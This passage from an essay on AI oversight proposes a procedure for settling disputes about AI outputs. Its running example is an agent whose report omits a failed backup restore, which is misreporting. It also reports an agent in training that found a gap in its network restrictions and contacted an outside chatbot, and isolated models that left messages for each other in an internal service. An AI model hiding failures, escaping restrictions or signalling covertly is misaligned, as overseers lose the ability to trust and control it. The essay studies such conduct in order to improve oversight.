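Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a longer account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They deny leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI models can still be monitored, and according to the letter he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she had asked for the access to end, the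 IT department failed to remove it, and she reported it within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. The three also mention a rumor about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

Part of the dispute is about the rules. OpenAI refers to clear policies, while the letter describes policies that people were still writing during the investigation. Settling this would require the policies as they stood on each date, the messages, and the findings of OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI holds most of that material and has not published it.

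The company wrote the policies, investigated the alleged breaches, chose the penalty and decided what to announce. Employers commonly do all of this, and confidentiality can be a good reason for saying little, as it was in some of the Arbitration Committee's cases. But an arbitrator who is personally involved in a case can leave it to the others, while a company can step aside from its own dispute only by handing the decision to somebody else. The three researchers addressed their letter to the board's safety committee, a Mission Advisory Council and the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's leaders appoint.

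*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the dismissals expose the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not a neutral source, but the problem exists whichever account is true. Even if OpenAI was right, its remaining employees cannot check that, and some may become more careful about disagreeing. The letter reports this fear among former colleagues, but nobody has published a count of how many share it.

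The letter also asks OpenAI to keep chief executive Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. In November, MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot program appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. With enough access, outside evaluators could see whether staff still raised objections and whether anyone answered them, though they would not normally decide who was right about a dismissal.

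### A proposal: first verdicts, then evidence

The following procedure is an original proposal based on the cases from Wikipedia, medical grading and AI judges. Nobody has tested it as a whole. It is for disputes about a single output or a single rule, such as the agent's report with the omitted step, and would not replace the process for deciding whether to release a model.

Three engineers and two AI judges receive the report, the log and the rule against dishonest reports. Each records a verdict, the reason for it and any fact that would change it, before seeing the others' verdicts. Suppose two engineers and one AI judge call the report dishonest. The third engineer disagrees because the log does not show whether the error message reached the agent. The second AI judge disagrees because every sentence in the report is true.

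One dissent is enough to open a dispute. The best support for this rule is that the retina specialists found disease on 22 scans where most of them had at first seen none. They would have missed those cases if only a majority could open a dispute.

Private verdicts lose much of their value if the judges are copies of one model. Two Wikipedia editors who agree are different people, but a developer can run the same model as many judges. The developer should therefore count all the verdicts from one model as a single verdict, and choose models that have seldom failed on the same past cases. People should also check a random sample of the reports that nobody disputed.

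Before anybody argues, a clerk with no vote collects the facts the overseers asked for. In this case, the clerk reruns the trial restore and finds that the error message does reach the agent. The third engineer now agrees, without any argument, that the report is dishonest. The discussion of the Anti-Defamation League supports putting this step first, because an editor there answered one accusation by reading the letter it was based on.

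Anybody can read the history of a Wikipedia article, and its editors can't alter it. An agent's logs are less dependable, because the team that built the agent may control them and a capable agent may act in places the logs don't cover. In the July incident, according to 日本時事新聞, models that were supposed to be isolated from each other left messages in an internal service for storing software packages. The clerk should take evidence from systems that neither the agent nor its team can edit, and report anything missing.

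### Discussion and a closer

The overseers then exchange two rounds of anonymous written comments and vote again in private. Two rounds settled most of the disagreements among Duggan's radiologists, so a longer discussion would probably add little. In the example, one of the engineers who had called the report dishonest rereads the rule, decides that it covers only false statements, and changes sides. The overseers are still split three to two, but they now agree on the facts and disagree only about what "dishonest" means.

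An AI judge's change of mind may mean little, as GPT-4o's concessions to other models showed. A developer that trains AI judges on its staff's approval could also teach them to agree with whoever seems to be in charge. Anyone who changes their verdict should therefore have to name the fact or argument that persuaded them, and if an AI judge cannot, its first verdict should stand.

Next, a closer reads the comments and states the outcome with reasons. The closer must be uninvolved, and the developer should pick them at random from other teams. If closers could choose their own cases, they might avoid the most contentious ones, as some do on Wikipedia.

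The written reasons should cover which arguments the closer rejected and, as in OpenAI's rule about accepting risk, what would make the ruling wrong. In our example, the closer finds that the agent knew about the failed restore, that the rule's wording supports both readings, and that the overseers gave good arguments for each, so the outcome is "undecided".

An AI model might be able to do this job. Wikipedia's closers sign their work, and other editors remember it. Having a reputation discourages closers from making careless rulings, but it can also discourage brave ones. An AI closer would have no career to protect, so it might decide cases that people avoid, but it would also face no consequences for a bad ruling. The developer can partly make up for this by recording how often reviewers reverse each version of the model and withdrawing versions that are reversed too often.

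A developer can also test whether an AI model that closes disputes favors the result a manager wants. The developer could give the model 100 old disputes twice, changing only the line that says which result the launch manager hopes for. If 15 rulings move toward the manager's preference and 2 move away from it, the model should not close disputes.

Human closers inside a company also need protection because, unlike Wikipedia's volunteer editors, they might lose their salary if they annoy someone important. They will be more cautious if nobody can say clearly which conduct leads to dismissal.

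### Why a deployed model should not stay as it is by default

Wikipedia's default of keeping the old text works reasonably well because people have already read and criticized that text, and it stays the same while they argue. An agent moving customers' records keeps taking new, unreviewed actions, some of them irreversible. A team that wants to keep the agent running also has a reason to prolong the dispute.

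A model can keep running while people investigate a problem with it, as happened at OpenAI on September 20. 日本時事新聞 reports that an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A developer with such a control can stop a model first and settle any dispute about its behavior afterwards.

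A simple comparison shows when halting is worth it. Let *C* be the cost of holding the work until somebody decides, *L* the loss if the work goes wrong, and *p* the chance that it does. Holding is cheaper on average when

*pL* > *C*.

If a day's delay costs $2,000 and losing the customer's records would cost $500,000, the developer should hold the work whenever *p* is above 0.4%. A backup that has just failed a trial restore could easily carry more risk than that. But if the agent had skipped a spelling check and the worst result were a $50 correction, a day's delay would always cost more than it could save.

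So in the example, the agent needs a person's approval to move any more records until the dispute is over, but it can continue with harmless work. OpenAI already applies a cautious default to judgments about dangerous capabilities. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it has treated models as having crossed a dangerous capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

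Cautious defaults can also cause problems. One overseer who files too readily could hold up a whole department, and colleagues would then press that person to stop filing. Switching off a model can do harm if a hospital or a security team depends on it, and the older model that replaces it may be worse. Removing only the disputed permission is usually better than shutting everything down. The hold should last until somebody rules, because if it expired on a timer, the team that built the agent could simply wait, as an accused editor can on Wikipedia's incidents board.

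### Review by three people and a published precedent

One close in ten goes to three reviewers who took no part in the case. Half of these closes are appeals, and the developer picks the other half at random, because appeals alone would miss cases where people have given up. For 500 closes, that means 50 reviews, 25 of them random. If a tenth of all closes were wrong and reviewers always recognized a wrong one, the 25 random reviews would have a 93% chance of finding at least one.

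Wikipedia's record suggests that reviews are worth having. Of the 80 reviewed closes that Zhang found, a quarter were withdrawn or overturned, or had their discussions reopened. Editors at deletion review mainly consider whether the closer read the discussion reasonably, but this panel must also be able to interpret the rule, or a dispute like the one about "dishonest" would never end. The agent's team appeals because the hold is delaying its work. The panel rules two to one that a report is dishonest if it leaves out a failed step that the agent knew about and the omission hides a risk the reader would want to act on. By that definition, the agent's report was dishonest.

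Three reviewers who all report to the same vice president can be almost as dependent on each other as three copies of a model. Investigators can also lack independence because of who appoints them. On the Croatian Wikipedia, they were chosen by the people they were investigating. At least one reviewer should therefore come from outside the developer, with access to the same evidence as the others and a fixed term that the developer cannot cut short.

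The outside member should also hear any complaint that a manager has punished an overseer for filing a dispute, so that the accused manager does not decide whether the complaint is true. This would not have settled the October dismissals, which concerned the handling of confidential information rather than a verdict about an AI output.

Finally, the developer publishes the ruling as a precedent for every overseer. Wikipedia's list of perennial sources shows how much repeated argument this can prevent. The entry should include the facts, the panel's reasons, the dissent, and some cases the ruling does not cover, such as the skipped spelling check. If the details would reveal a security flaw or a customer's data, the developer can publish the definition without them.

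Precedents are more powerful and riskier when AI judges apply them, because copies of a judge can apply a bad precedent to thousands of reports in an afternoon. Wikipedia editors come across a precedent one article at a time, and some will notice when it does not fit. The developer should rerun its old disputes with each new precedent before it takes effect. If the panel expected 5 verdicts in 200 to change and 40 do, the precedent is too broad. Agents trained on the judges' approval may also learn which omissions the precedents allow, so the developer should keep some test cases out of their training.

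### What it would cost

As an illustration, suppose that overseers make 10,000 judgments and that 5% of them, or 500, remain contested and need a closer. If each close takes 20 minutes, closing them all takes about 167 hours. If 50 of those closes also take an hour from each of three people, that adds 150 hours. The total is about 317 hours, or a little under two minutes per original judgment.

That total leaves out the discussions of contested cases and the checks that people must make on some of the undisputed judgments, both of which take a lot of time. If three human overseers each spend 10 minutes discussing every contested case, the discussions take more time than the closes.

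| Work | Cases | Staff time per case | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing disputes | 500 | 20 minutes | 167 |
| Review by three people | 50 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Discussion by three human overseers | 500 | 30 minutes | 250 |
| Random checks of undisputed judgments | 300 | 20 minutes | 100 |
| Total | | | 667 |

The estimate depends on how hard the cases are and how many are contested. Wikipedia's closers spend several hours on their most complicated discussions, and if the average close took two hours, closing alone would take 1,000 hours. If 15% of the judgments were contested instead of 5%, the total would rise from 667 hours to 1,800. These figures exclude the cost of delayed work, which could be larger than the cost of the staff.

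Staff could save time by using AI judges for the discussion and having an AI model draft the closer's summary. I would be more hesitant to replace the three reviewers or the people who do the random checks with AI, because they are meant to catch mistakes that the AI judges share.

Good precedents would save time without removing anyone from the process. If they prevented a fifth of the disputes, the next 10,000 judgments would take about 113 fewer hours, which is more time than the random checks take. But disputes also become rarer when overseers are afraid to file them. A developer can use the random checks to detect this. If people find more errors among the undisputed judgments as the number of disputes falls, overseers have probably stopped disputing judgments they think are wrong.
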